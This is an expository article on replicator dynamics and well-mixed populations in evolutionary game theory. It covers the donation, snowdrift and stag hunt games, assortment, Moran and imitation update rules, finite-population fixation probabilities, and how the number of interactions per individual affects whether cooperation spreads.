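# Replicator dynamics and well-mixed populations: when complete-graph models of cooperation are appropriate

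## The replicator equation and the games it is used on

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. A strategy is a behaviour that an individual follows, such as helping or refusing to help. A payoff is what an individual gains or loses in one interaction, given its own strategy and its partner's. A strategy's share is the fraction of the population that follows it. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, connected payoffs to shares with a rule that later authors named the replicator equation. Under this rule, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average.

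Much of the work with the equation concerns cooperation, meaning behaviour that costs an individual something and benefits another. The equation usually assumes a well-mixed population, in which every individual is equally likely to interact with every other. As a network, this population is a complete graph, in which every individual is linked to every other and, read literally, interacts with all of them. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, count both random and all-to-all interaction as well mixed, because in either case an individual in effect plays against the population's average strategy. In the most studied game about cooperation, the well-mixed assumption leads to a population with no cooperators. But cooperation is common in nature, so modellers need to know what produces that result.

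### From growth rates to shares

Biologists were treating payoffs as reproductive success before anyone had written an equation for how a population's strategies change over time. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wanted to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often fight harmlessly, as male snakes do when they wrestle without using their fangs. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies and scored the results by their likely effect on reproduction. They then looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly one that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population has adopted it. This tests whether a population will stay where it is, but not how it gets there or how fast.

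Taylor and Jonker supplied the motion by adding one premise, that the number of individuals using a strategy grows at a rate equal to the strategy's average payoff. With two strategies the derivation takes a few lines. Let m be the number of cooperators and n the number of defectors, and let u and v be their average payoffs. The premise is then

dm/dt = u·m and dn/dt = v·n.

The share of cooperators is x = m/(m + n). The whole population grows at the average payoff, xu + (1−x)v, so the cooperators' share changes according to how far u lies above or below that average:

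dx/dt = x[u − xu − (1−x)v] = x(1−x)(u − v).

The sign of u − v sets the direction of change. The factor x(1−x) is largest when the two types are equally common and zero when either is missing, because the equation has no mutation term to bring back a strategy that has died out. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff leaves u − v unchanged, so it does not affect the dynamics.

The well-mixed assumption is used to calculate u and v, the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. A game with two strategies has four payoffs. A cooperator receives R when it meets another cooperator and S when it meets a defector. A defector receives T from a cooperator and P from another defector. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and a fraction x of the population cooperates, then on average a fraction x of both cooperators' and defectors' partners cooperate. So u = xR + (1−x)S and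 v = xT + (1−x)P.

Both expressions are straight lines in x, and so is their difference, which runs from S − P when cooperators are very rare to R − T when they are very common. A straight line crosses zero at most once. That is why, as Hauert (2003), in *2×2 games*, sets out, only four kinds of outcome exist (ties aside). If u − v is positive all the way, cooperators take over, and if it is negative all the way, defectors do. If it starts positive and ends negative, each type does better when rare and the two coexist. If it starts negative and ends positive, each type does better when common and the starting point decides. In the last two cases the crossing lies at

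x = (S − P)/(T + S − R − P).

### Three games

Most work on cooperation uses the games below. The symbols b and c stand for a benefit and a cost, but their meanings differ slightly between the donation game and the snowdrift game.

| Game | R | S | T | P | u − v | Outcome when well mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation, b = 3, c = 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Defectors take over |
| Snowdrift, b = 3, c = 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 − 2.5x | Stable mixture, 80% cooperators |
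| Stag hunt | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.39x − 0.19 | Cooperators take over from above 49%, defectors from below |

In the donation game a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays and gives nothing. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the family of games in which T > R > P > S: each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. A cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. The benefit cancels, and the equation reduces to

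dx/dt = −c·x(1−x).

The odds of cooperators to defectors shrink by the factor e^(−ct), where one unit of time is the time in which a type with a payoff of 1 multiplies by e, about 2.7. With c = 1, a population that starts at 90% cooperators has odds of 9 to 1, and it reaches even odds when e^t = 9, at t = ln 9, or about 2.2. By t = 4.4 cooperators are down to 10%. Starting closer to full cooperation only delays their decline. Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, starts a simulated prisoner's dilemma at 99% cooperators and they still go extinct; with the donation payoffs above they would fall to half at t = ln 99, about 4.6. A larger benefit, even b = 300, would not change how the shares evolve, since in a well-mixed population defectors collect as much of the benefit as cooperators do.

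Cooperators can grow in number while their share of the population falls, so anyone comparing the model with counts of real organisms should distinguish the two. In the run that starts at 90% cooperators, their per-capita growth rate is 3x − 1, which stays positive until their share x drops to one third, at t ≈ 2.9. By then there are about 16 times as many cooperators as at the start and nearly 300 times as many defectors.

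The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a drift. The value of a clear road is b, which both drivers get if either shovels, and the total cost of clearing it is c, which two cooperators split. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives the payoffs as R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. Cooperating is the better response to a defector, because shovelling alone beats staying stuck, but defecting is the better response to a cooperator. Each type therefore spreads when rare, and any population that starts with both types settles at a cooperator share of 1 − c/(2b − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, that share is 0.8.

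Players in the mixture still earn less than they would if everyone cooperated. At 80% cooperators the average payoff is 2.4, against 2.5 under full cooperation. The gap grows quickly with the cost c. At c = 2.5 the mixture holds only 29% cooperators, and the average payoff is about 0.86, less than half of the 1.75 under full cooperation. When c is between b and 2b, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and cooperators disappear.

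Hawk and Mouse, two of the fighting strategies in Maynard Smith and Price's simulations, have the same structure. Hawk always attacks dangerously, while Mouse never does and retreats when attacked. Mouse averaged 29 against Mouse and 19.5 against Hawk, while Hawk averaged 80 against Mouse and −19.5 against Hawk. Putting these payoffs into the formula for the crossing gives a stable mixture with 43% Mouse, in which both types earn about 24. But Bully, a third strategy from the same simulations, attacks opponents that do not fight back and gives way to those that do. It would earn about 37 in that mixture and would spread, so the equation's prediction holds only for the strategies included in the model.

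The stag hunt goes back to a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each player does best by making the same choice as the partner, whether that is to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Roca and colleagues use, R = 1, S = 0.01, T = 0.8 and P = 0.2, cooperators and defectors earn the same when the cooperators' share is 0.19/0.39, or about 0.49. This point is unstable, so a population at 52% cooperators goes to full cooperation and one at 45% goes to full defection. The change is slow at first. At 45%, the cooperators' share falls by about 0.004 per unit of time, against 0.25 in the donation game at the same share, so an observer who stopped early could mistake the population for a stable mixture.

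In the stag hunt used in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018), a shared stag is worth 1, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare is worth between 0 and 1 whatever the partner does. The boundary, which is the share of cooperators above which cooperation spreads, then equals the value of the hare. If a hare is worth less than half a stag, cooperation is risk dominant, meaning that a larger range of starting points leads to it. If a hare is worth three quarters of a stag, cooperation spreads only when more than 75% of the population already cooperates. A well-mixed model therefore can't predict the outcome of a stag hunt without an estimate of the starting share of cooperators.

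### How much rests on the growth premise

Taylor and Jonker gave two interpretations of the premise. Individuals may bear offspring that inherit their strategy, with the more successful leaving more of them, or individuals may switch to strategies that are doing well. The second interpretation lets economists apply the equation to people. The same equation also emerges from random births and deaths in a finite population as the population grows large. Under either interpretation, Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the equation: an infinite population, random meetings or meetings with everybody, no mutation, and change that is linear in payoff differences.

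When there are only two strategies, the linearity affects how fast the population changes but not the outcome, at least in continuous time. Any rule under which the type with the higher payoff reproduces faster, by any amount, moves x in the same direction as the replicator equation at every point. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, assumes only a rule of this kind and finds that defectors take over when the whole population plays a single prisoner's dilemma.

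In Taylor and Jonker's version for separate generations, x changes by x(u − average)/(1 + average) in one generation, where "average" is the population's mean payoff. In the donation game, a population with 90% cooperators falls to about 87% in one generation. The resting points are the same as in continuous time, but the population can overshoot them because it moves in jumps. Taylor and Jonker found a game with three strategies in which a mixture that is stable in continuous time is unstable with separate generations.

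Individuals also live or die for reasons unrelated to the game, so modellers write the growth rate as 1 + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection, or how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. Selection is weak when w is close to zero. In the replicator equation the 1 cancels and w multiplies u − v, so w only rescales time. With w = 0.01, cooperators in the donation game still die out, but they take about 220 units of time to fall from 90% to 50%, instead of 2.2. In a finite population w matters more, because chance can outweigh a small difference in payoff.

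The outcome can change if growth depends on something other than payoff that differs between the types. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) adds two such effects to the equation. Each type grows better as it becomes less rare, because mates are easier to find, and worse as it becomes crowded. The net effect favours whichever type is in the minority. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always costs the same amount, as in the donation game, a stable mixture with cooperators in the minority then becomes possible if the cost is low enough, though a population with very few cooperators still loses them. Measured against growth terms of order 1, the limit on the cost falls from 0.658 to 0.376 to 0.176 as the difficulty of finding mates extends to more common types. These effects are specific to organisms that mate within their own type, but they show that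 "growth equals payoff" is a claim about biology, which a modeller should check.

### Assortment

The derivation does not assume random meetings until it reaches the values of u and v. Dropping that assumption in the donation game gives a condition that covers many models of cooperation.

Let p be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates and q the chance that a defector's partner does. A cooperator earns bp − c on average and a defector earns bq. The difference is b(p − q) − c. The quantity p − q is the assortment of the population, and a cooperator out-earns a defector only if

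b × assortment > c.

The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1−x)(b × assortment − c), so cooperation spreads only when b × assortment exceeds c. In a large well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors both meet cooperators with probability x, the cooperators' share of the population. Assortment is therefore zero, and defectors win whenever cooperation has a cost. This result depends only on the mixing, which allowed Bergstrom to sort the possible explanations of cooperation. In the models Bergstrom considered, where groups form, reproduce and disperse, cooperation survives only if the game among a group's founders is not a prisoner's dilemma or the matching is assortative.

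With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators need an assortment above one third to spread. If 80% of cooperators' partners cooperate and 40% of defectors' partners do, assortment is 0.4 and cooperators spread. Bergstrom shows that, under a simple model of inheritance in which parents pair up at random, the assortment between two relatives equals their relatedness, the probability that they share a rare gene. The condition then becomes Hamilton's rule, the classic result on when animals should help kin. Helping full siblings spreads because their relatedness is one half and 3 × 0.5 exceeds 1, but helping half siblings does not, because their relatedness is one quarter and 3 × 0.25 is less than 1.

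Assortment can change with the share of cooperators. Bergstrom also studied individuals that carry an imperfect label, "cooperator" or "defector", and pair only with others of the same label. Suppose labels are right 80% of the time. When cooperators are very rare or very common, nearly everyone's partner is of the common type, and assortment falls to zero. It peaks at 0.36 when the population is evenly split. For b = 3 and c = 1, that peak is just high enough for cooperation to persist. Cooperators decline from any share below one third, but from a higher start the population settles at two thirds cooperators. This mixture depends on how individuals are matched. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, let cooperators refuse any partner labelled a defector, even when they carried that label themselves. The mixture then disappeared, and with fairly reliable labels the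 population ended up all of one type, depending on where it began.

The short condition belongs to the donation game, where cooperating costs the same whoever the partner is. For other games Sobkowicz gives the full difference in payoffs. Writing a for assortment, it is

u − v = S − P + a(R − S) + x(1−a)(R + P − S − T).

In the donation game the last bracket is zero and the expression reduces to ab − c. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 1 the bracket is not zero, and an assortment above one sixth turns the stable mixture into full cooperation. That is half the assortment needed in the donation game for the same b and c. In the stag hunt above, an assortment of about 0.19 removes the boundary, so cooperators spread even from very small numbers.

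## What a complete-graph model assumes about individuals

The replicator equation tracks the shares of strategies, not individuals. Applying it to a real population therefore requires an assumption about how individuals interact, and "well-mixed" can mean two things. On the strict reading, which takes the complete graph literally, every individual plays all N − 1 others before anyone reproduces. On the sampling reading, each individual plays a few random partners, perhaps only one.

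Well-mixed populations are currently modelled both as complete graphs and through random pairwise meetings. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) treats the well-mixed population as a complete graph whose links all have the same weight. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (2026) likewise gives each of the N individuals in its well-mixed population N − 1 neighbours. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (Morandotti and Orlando, 2025) instead has each individual meet one random other at each step.

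### Same expected payoff, very different workload

Suppose that i of the N individuals cooperate. A cooperator has N − 1 possible partners, of whom i − 1 cooperate, because it can't play itself. A defector also has N − 1 possible partners, but all i cooperators are among them. If everyone plays everyone, the average payoffs are

u = [R(i − 1) + S(N − i)]/(N − 1) for a cooperator and

v = [T·i + P(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1) for a defector.

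A cooperator that plays a single random partner receives R with probability (i − 1)/(N − 1) and S otherwise, so its expected payoff is again u. The expected payoff per game is the same with four or forty random partners.

The number of partners affects how much payoffs vary among individuals of the same type. With the donation payoffs b = 3 and c = 1 in a large population of half cooperators, a cooperator with one partner earns either 2 or −1, while one that plays everybody earns an average of 0.5 per game. These differences can average out. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* reports simulations of the snowdrift game with 10,000 individuals, four random partners each and weak selection (w = 0.01). The cooperators' share settled at the value the replicator equation predicts, even when one type was rare.

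In a population of 10,000, the strict reading requires each individual to interact with all 9,999 others, which makes 49,995,000 interactions in total, since each involves two individuals. If an interaction took a minute and individuals could manage only one at a time, nobody could reproduce for almost seven days. If each individual needs only four partners, the total falls to 20,000. So the observation that no animal meets 10,000 others does not by itself rule out the replicator equation.

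However, two models that give individuals the same expected payoffs can predict different outcomes. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) compares two models of games like the stag hunt in which individuals occasionally switch strategy at random. When everyone plays everyone, the population spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant state, which is hunting hares if a hare is worth 3 and half a stag is worth 5. When individuals play one random partner per round, the population spends nearly all its time hunting stags, provided that it is large and random switches are rare enough.

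### The missing partner

Subtracting v from u in the donation game gives

u − v = −[c + b/(N − 1)].

In an infinite population the cooperator's deficit is c. The extra term in a finite population arises because individuals don't play against themselves. A cooperator therefore has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has, so it misses a benefit b in one of its N − 1 interactions. In the terms of the previous section, a finite complete graph has an assortment of −1/(N − 1) rather than zero.

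For b = 3 and c = 1, the deficit is 1.03 at N = 100 and 1.0003 at N = 10,000, so in most populations the correction is too small to matter. In a group of four, it doubles the deficit to 2. The correction also shifts the resting points of other games. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 1, the two types earn the same when 0.8N − 1 individuals cooperate, which is 79% of a population of 100 but 70% of a population of ten. In the stag hunt with a boundary at 49%, a population of ten needs seven cooperators before cooperators earn more than defectors.

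A similar term appears, and can be much larger, when individuals compete for reproduction with the partners they have just played. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* gives the deficit then as c plus b divided by the number of partners. With four partners, the deficit is 1.75 instead of 1 at any population size, because a quarter of a cooperator's help goes to its rival. In the snowdrift game, the stable share of cooperators falls from 80% to 67%. On a complete graph, every rival is also a partner, but only one of N − 1 partners, so the effect shrinks as the population grows. The sampling interpretation gives the standard equation only if individuals draw their rivals separately from their partners.

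### From single births to the equation

To derive the replicator equation from individual behaviour, a modeller needs an update rule that determines who reproduces or is imitated and who is replaced. The Moran process is the most common. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population, so the population size stays constant. Fitness is again 1 + w × payoff. Nowak and colleagues point out that the same step can describe learning, where a random individual chooses a teacher with probability proportional to the teacher's fitness and copies it.

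In a population of 100 individuals, half of them cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, cooperators earn 0.48 on average and defectors 1.52, so their fitnesses are 1.048 and 1.152. The next parent is a cooperator with probability 47.7%, and the individual its offspring replaces is a defector with probability 50%. The number of cooperators therefore rises by one with probability 23.8%, falls by one with probability 26.2%, and otherwise stays the same. Over one generation, which is 100 steps, it falls by about 2.3 on average.

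Chance easily hides that trend, since the random ups and downs of 100 such steps have a standard deviation of about 7 individuals. With 10,000 individuals the trend is still 2.3 percentage points per generation, but the scatter is only 0.7 points. With a million it is 0.07. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, carried out this step in general. They wrote the change in a strategy's share as a trend plus a noise term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and as N grows without limit only the trend remains. For the Moran process it is

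dx/dt = w·x(1 − x)(u − v)/(1 + w × average payoff).

This is the adjusted replicator equation. It differs from the standard one in its denominator, which slows change when the population's average payoff is high. As a result, adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes the speed, whereas it has no effect in the standard equation.

Traulsen and colleagues obtained the standard equation from a different rule. The Moran process requires information about everybody's fitness, whereas in their rule a random individual looks at just one other and adopts its strategy with probability

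1/2 + (w/2) × (the other's payoff − its own)/(largest possible difference).

If two individuals have equal payoffs, one that looks at the other switches with probability 50%. In the population of 100 above, a cooperator that looks at a defector switches with probability 51.3%, and a defector that looks at a cooperator switches with probability 48.7%. As N grows large, the dynamics approach the standard replicator equation, with time rescaled by a constant.

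The two limits have the same resting points, so within a single population the choice of update rule affects only speed. For b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9, with payoffs raised by c to keep them positive, the equations of Traulsen and colleagues take defectors from 10% to 50% in about 4.3 generations under the Moran process and 7.3 under pairwise comparison. Someone fitting a model to measured rates of change therefore needs to know the update rule.

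If selection is weak, the Moran process also gives the standard equation, because the denominator is then close to 1. Morandotti and Orlando proved this for any finite number of strategies, provided that w shrinks as N grows, but more slowly than 1/N. If w shrinks as fast as 1/N, randomness remains in the limit. *Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* (2026) extends these results to more general sets of strategies and obtains the replicator equation with random drift, the equation without drift, or drift alone, depending on the scaling.

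The difference between the two equations becomes serious when two populations play against each other, because each has its own average payoff and no single rescaling of time can turn one equation into the other. Traulsen and colleagues used Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, in which females are coy or fast, males are faithful or philandering, and each type's success depends on the mix in the other sex. The shares of each type circle the mixed state forever under the standard equation but settle into it under the adjusted one. In finite populations, they spiral outwards at any size under pairwise comparison, but under the Moran process they spiral outwards only below a critical size and inwards above it. Anyone modelling two populations has to derive the equations for the case at hand, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) does for citizens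 and inspectors whose numbers differ.

### One game each can be enough

Under Traulsen and colleagues' rule, individuals compare average payoffs, which assumes they play many games, and they sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, dropped both features. In this model, each individual plays one game with a random partner, and then a random individual compares its payoff with another's. It copies the other only if the other did better, with a probability proportional to the difference. The large-population limit is again the standard replicator equation.

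This works because the rule is linear. Defectors with higher payoffs convert cooperators at a rate proportional to the payoff difference, and cooperators with higher payoffs convert defectors in the same way. The net flow is therefore proportional to the signed payoff difference, which averages to u − v however noisy the individual payoffs are. Under the sampling reading, this means one game per individual can be enough.

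Without linearity, the argument fails and the resting point can move. Suppose individuals in the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 1 copy anyone who did better by any margin. A cooperator earns 2.5 or 2 from its single game, and a defector earns 3 or 0. The cooperator did better whenever the defector met another defector, which happens with probability 1 − x, and worse with probability x. The population settles at 50% cooperators instead of 80%. So the earlier finding that linearity affects only the speed holds when growth depends on average payoffs, but it can fail when individuals act on the result of a single game.

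Many simulations use the Fermi rule, in which an individual copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w × difference)), where the difference is the other's payoff minus its own. Traulsen (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, applied this S-shaped curve from physics to games in finite populations. According to *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), the rule's large-population limit is not the replicator equation, though the two agree when selection is weak. If individuals compare average payoffs, the limit also has the same resting points as the replicator equation for two strategies, because the probability of copying is above one half exactly when the other's payoff is higher.

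### How chance can decide the outcome

In a finite population of N individuals without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over completely, which is called fixation. Sometimes the less successful strategy reaches fixation. If payoffs have no effect, each individual's descendants are equally likely to take over the population, so a single newcomer's strategy reaches fixation with probability 1/N.

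For the donation game under the Fermi rule, with individuals comparing average payoffs, Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give an exact formula. Let D = w[c + b/(N − 1)], the deficit weighted by the intensity of selection. Then i cooperators take over with probability

(e^(D·i) − 1)/(e^(D·N) − 1).

The table applies it to a population of 100 with b = 3 and c = 1.

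| w | N × w | One cooperator takes over | Fifty cooperators take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.95% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.57% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |

The replicator equation predicts that cooperators die out in every row except the first. At w = 0.01 it predicts the outcome in a single population of 100 poorly, since cooperators that start as half the population take over more than a third of the time. A lone defector among 99 cooperators, which the equation predicts will always spread, takes over in only 1.6% of cases at that intensity, because most newcomers die out by chance while they are rare.

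The product N × w mostly determines how much chance matters. A population of 10,000 with w = 0.001 has the same product as the last row, and cooperators that start as half of it take over about 0.7% of the time. Traulsen and Hauert recover the replicator equation's result when N × w is much greater than 1. When it is much less than 1, they find that in a large population playing a game like the stag hunt, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer if the boundary lies below one third. The replicator equation has no counterpart to this rule. If a hare is worth a quarter of a stag, for instance, selection helps a single stag hunter spread, although under the equation stag hunters die out from any start below 25%.

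A stable mixture lasts forever in the replicator equation, but in a finite population one type eventually disappears. Traulsen and Hauert note that the time until this happens grows exponentially with the population size N. In the snowdrift game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, the exponential factor is about e^(0.005N), which is 1.6 for 100 individuals and about 5 × 10²¹ for 10,000, so only the larger population stays mixed for any practical purpose.

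The two types are also not equally likely to take over when the mixture breaks up. In the population of 100, starting from half cooperators, the Fermi rule ends in full cooperation more than 99% of the time, because the mixture of about 80% cooperators is much closer to full cooperation than to full defection. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, analysed this for the Moran process and found that the mismatch between the equation and the final outcome persists in large populations. For two-player games with a stable mixture anywhere other than 50%, the final outcome looks as if one type had always been better. The equation can therefore be right about the mixture an observer sees without predicting how it ends.

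### What to check before using the equation

One of Roca and colleagues' four assumptions is the absence of mutation, which they consider harmless because modellers can add a mutation term. The other three, combined with the requirements of the individual-level rules above, give seven conditions to check.

1. The population is large. N × w should be well above 1, or chance will decide many outcomes. In groups of a few dozen or fewer, the term b/(N − 1) also matters.
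2. Partners are random. Assortment should be close to zero, and in the donation game a value above c/b reverses the prediction.
3. Individuals have enough interactions. Their payoffs should lie close to the average for their type, unless the update rule is linear, in which case a single game can do.
4. Interactions last equally long. A complete graph with identical weights gives every pair the same amount of play. If pairs of cooperators stay together longer than other pairs, x no longer measures how much of its time a cooperator spends with other cooperators.
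5. Competition is independent of interaction. An individual's rivals should not be the few partners it has just helped. On networks, whether they are can depend on the order of births and deaths.
6. Games involve two players at a time. Fontanari's derivation also covers games in larger groups, so the replicator equation itself survives. But u − v may then no longer be a straight line in x, and more than the four outcomes of two-player games become possible.
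7. Reproduction or imitation is linear in payoff. With few games per individual, departures from linearity can move the resting point.

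## Counting how many interactions each individual has

If each individual meets only a few random partners before it reproduces or changes strategy, its payoff depends partly on luck, whereas the replicator equation uses the average payoff of its type. Whether this difference matters depends mostly on how payoffs affect reproduction or imitation. This section assumes that partners change every time and that all games last equally long.

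### Luck in a single game

In a large population where half the individuals cooperate and each plays the donation game once with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator is equally likely to earn 2 or −1, and a defector is equally likely to earn 3 or 0. A random cooperator earns more than a random defector only if the cooperator met a cooperator and the defector met a defector, which happens a quarter of the time. In the other three cases the defector earns more, by 1 in two of them and by 4 in the third. All four cases are equally likely, so the defector earns 1 more on average, which is the cost c.

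Under a linear update rule, such as Fontanari's, only the defectors' average payoff lead matters. If the rule instead depends only on who has the higher payoff, and not on the size of the difference, defectors win three comparisons for every one they lose. They still spread, but half as fast as they would if individuals compared average payoffs and the defector won every time.

In the donation game, luck cannot reverse defectors' advantage as long as individuals copy each other by comparing scores. Both types draw partners from the same population, so cooperators' average scores have the same distribution as defectors', only lower by c. A defector is therefore always more likely to have the higher score. With half the population cooperating, a cooperator outscores a defector in 25% of comparisons after one game, 14% after four, 6% after ten and about 2% after twenty.

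Other games lack this symmetry. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 2 or 2.5 per game, while defectors earn 3 or nothing. The previous section found that the stable mixture falls from 80% to 50% cooperators when individuals play once and copy anyone who scored higher by any margin. The table shows how the mixture changes when they play more games before comparing average scores.

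| Games before each comparison | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 10 | 79% |
| Very many | 80% |

The share overshoots at four games because only a few scores are possible. Even under this rule, the least linear one possible, three games bring the mixture close to the replicator equation's prediction.

### Luck and the strength of selection

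Individuals may also differ in how often they play. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, studied finite populations in which each individual has a random number of interactions, so two individuals with the same strategy can earn different payoffs. They found that this randomness reduces the intensity of selection, or raises its "temperature" in the language of physics, so chance counts for more and payoffs for less.

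The Fermi rule, the S-shaped copying rule of the previous section, gives a rough size for the effect when luck comes from partners rather than the number of games. In the donation game with half cooperators and w = 1, a defector that compared average payoffs would copy a cooperator with probability 26.9%. If each has played one game, the average probability over the four possible comparisons is 35.9%. Comparing average payoffs would give the same probability at w = 0.58, so the effective intensity of selection is 0.58. At w = 0.1, the effective intensity is 0.099, almost unchanged. As w grows, the effective intensity levels off at about 1.1, because the cooperator still has the higher payoff in a quarter of the comparisons.

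In a finite population, the lower intensity also makes it more likely that the less successful strategy takes over.

Woelfing and Traulsen (2009), in *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, studied the extreme case in which a single interaction determines each payoff. They showed analytically that under weak selection the result is the same as when everyone interacts with the whole population. Under strong selection, both the fixation probabilities and the dynamics differ. In the snowdrift game, with one game each under the Fermi rule, the population settles at 79.9% cooperators when the selection strength w is 0.1, 73% when w = 1, 57% when w = 3 and 50% when w = 10.

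*Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) derives the same limit starting from a single encounter. Each meeting multiplies the numbers of a type by a factor that depends on the partner's type. Because partners are random, the change in shares is random too. As a type has more meetings in one time step, its growth rate converges to the average over partners, by the law of large numbers, and the replicator equation follows. The equation becomes exact only when both the population and the number of meetings grow without limit. Payoffs here are logarithms of growth factors, so a payoff of 0.1 means that one meeting multiplies a type's numbers by e^0.1.

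Bettencourt and colleagues, like Bergstrom, trace the failure of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to random matching. They point out that several common extensions of the replicator equation, such as games with more players or payoffs that are not linear in the shares, keep random matching and therefore do not help cooperators either. They reserve "well-mixed" for a different case, in which both players have the same probability of cooperating. Cooperation can win in that case if its benefit exceeds its cost, because growth then rises when everybody becomes more cooperative together. Under random matching, however, a cooperator does not outgrow the defectors around it.

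### When the whole population plays few games between births

In the models so far, every individual has played at least once. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006), studied populations in which most individuals may not have played when the next birth occurs. In each round, s random pairs play the game one after another, and an individual can be in several pairs or none. One birth and one death then follow as in the Moran process, except that an individual's fitness is the payoff it earned in that round. All payoffs return to zero before the next round. The number s is the ratio of two time scales because it is the number of interactions between two births. As s grows without limit, the model approaches the strict reading of the complete graph.

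They calculated the outcome for 100 individuals and several values of s. One of their games, Harmony, has no dilemma, because cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Replicator equation | One pair per birth (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.01 | Cooperators take over | Defectors take over |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Boundary at 49% cooperators | Defectors take over |
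| Snowdrift | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.01 | Stable mixture, 19% cooperators | Defectors take over |

In Harmony, cooperators lose from almost any starting point when s is very small, but the usual result holds by s = 10. In the stag hunt, the threshold above which cooperation spreads rises as s falls, and it disappears at s = 1. In the snowdrift game, the population stays near 19% cooperators for a long time when s = 100. This temporary mixture has fewer cooperators at s = 10, and at s = 5 there is no mixture and the population drifts towards full defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors win as usual, but from a wider range of starting points.

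The case s = 1 is simple enough to work out by hand. With probability x² both players are cooperators, and a cooperator is certain to reproduce. With probability (1−x)² both are defectors, and a defector reproduces. With probability 2x(1−x) the pair is mixed, and the cooperator reproduces with probability S/(S + T). The chance that the next parent is a cooperator is therefore

x² + 2x(1−x)·S/(S + T).

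The individual that dies is a cooperator with probability x. Subtracting x gives the expected change in the number of cooperators per birth:

x(1−x)(S − T)/(S + T).

R and P no longer affect the outcome. Two cooperators who play each other may earn a great deal, but nobody else has a payoff to compare with theirs. Only pairs of one cooperator and one defector matter, and in those the strategy with the larger of S and T wins. T is larger in all the cooperation games in the table, so defectors win.

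Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, in *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation*, illustrate the same mechanism with another stag hunt, in which R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2 and half the population cooperates. When many pairs play, a quarter are pairs of cooperators, a quarter are pairs of defectors and half are mixed, so the two types earn equal totals. If only one pair plays, it is as likely to be two cooperators as two defectors, so these cases together favour neither type. In a mixed pair, however, the defector is five times as likely as the cooperator to reproduce, so overall the next parent is a defector two thirds of the time.

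Restricting interactions to one pair (s = 1) greatly reduces the chance that cooperators take over in the Harmony game. For a population of 100, the exact formula in Roca and colleagues' 2009 review gives a 66% chance when 99 individuals cooperate, 12% when 95 do and 1.5% when 90 do. Without the restriction, cooperators would take over from almost any start.

How many games does it take to undo this? Suppose that cooperators are very rare. A round then includes a cooperator with probability of about 2sx, and that cooperator has earned S. The defectors together have earned T from that pair and 2P from each of the other s − 1 pairs. Cooperators increase only if their chance of reproducing exceeds their share x, which requires

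2s·S > S + T + 2(s − 1)P.

This holds from s = 3 in Harmony and from s = 6 in the snowdrift game. The snowdrift threshold is consistent with the calculations of Roca and colleagues, who found no mixture at s = 5.

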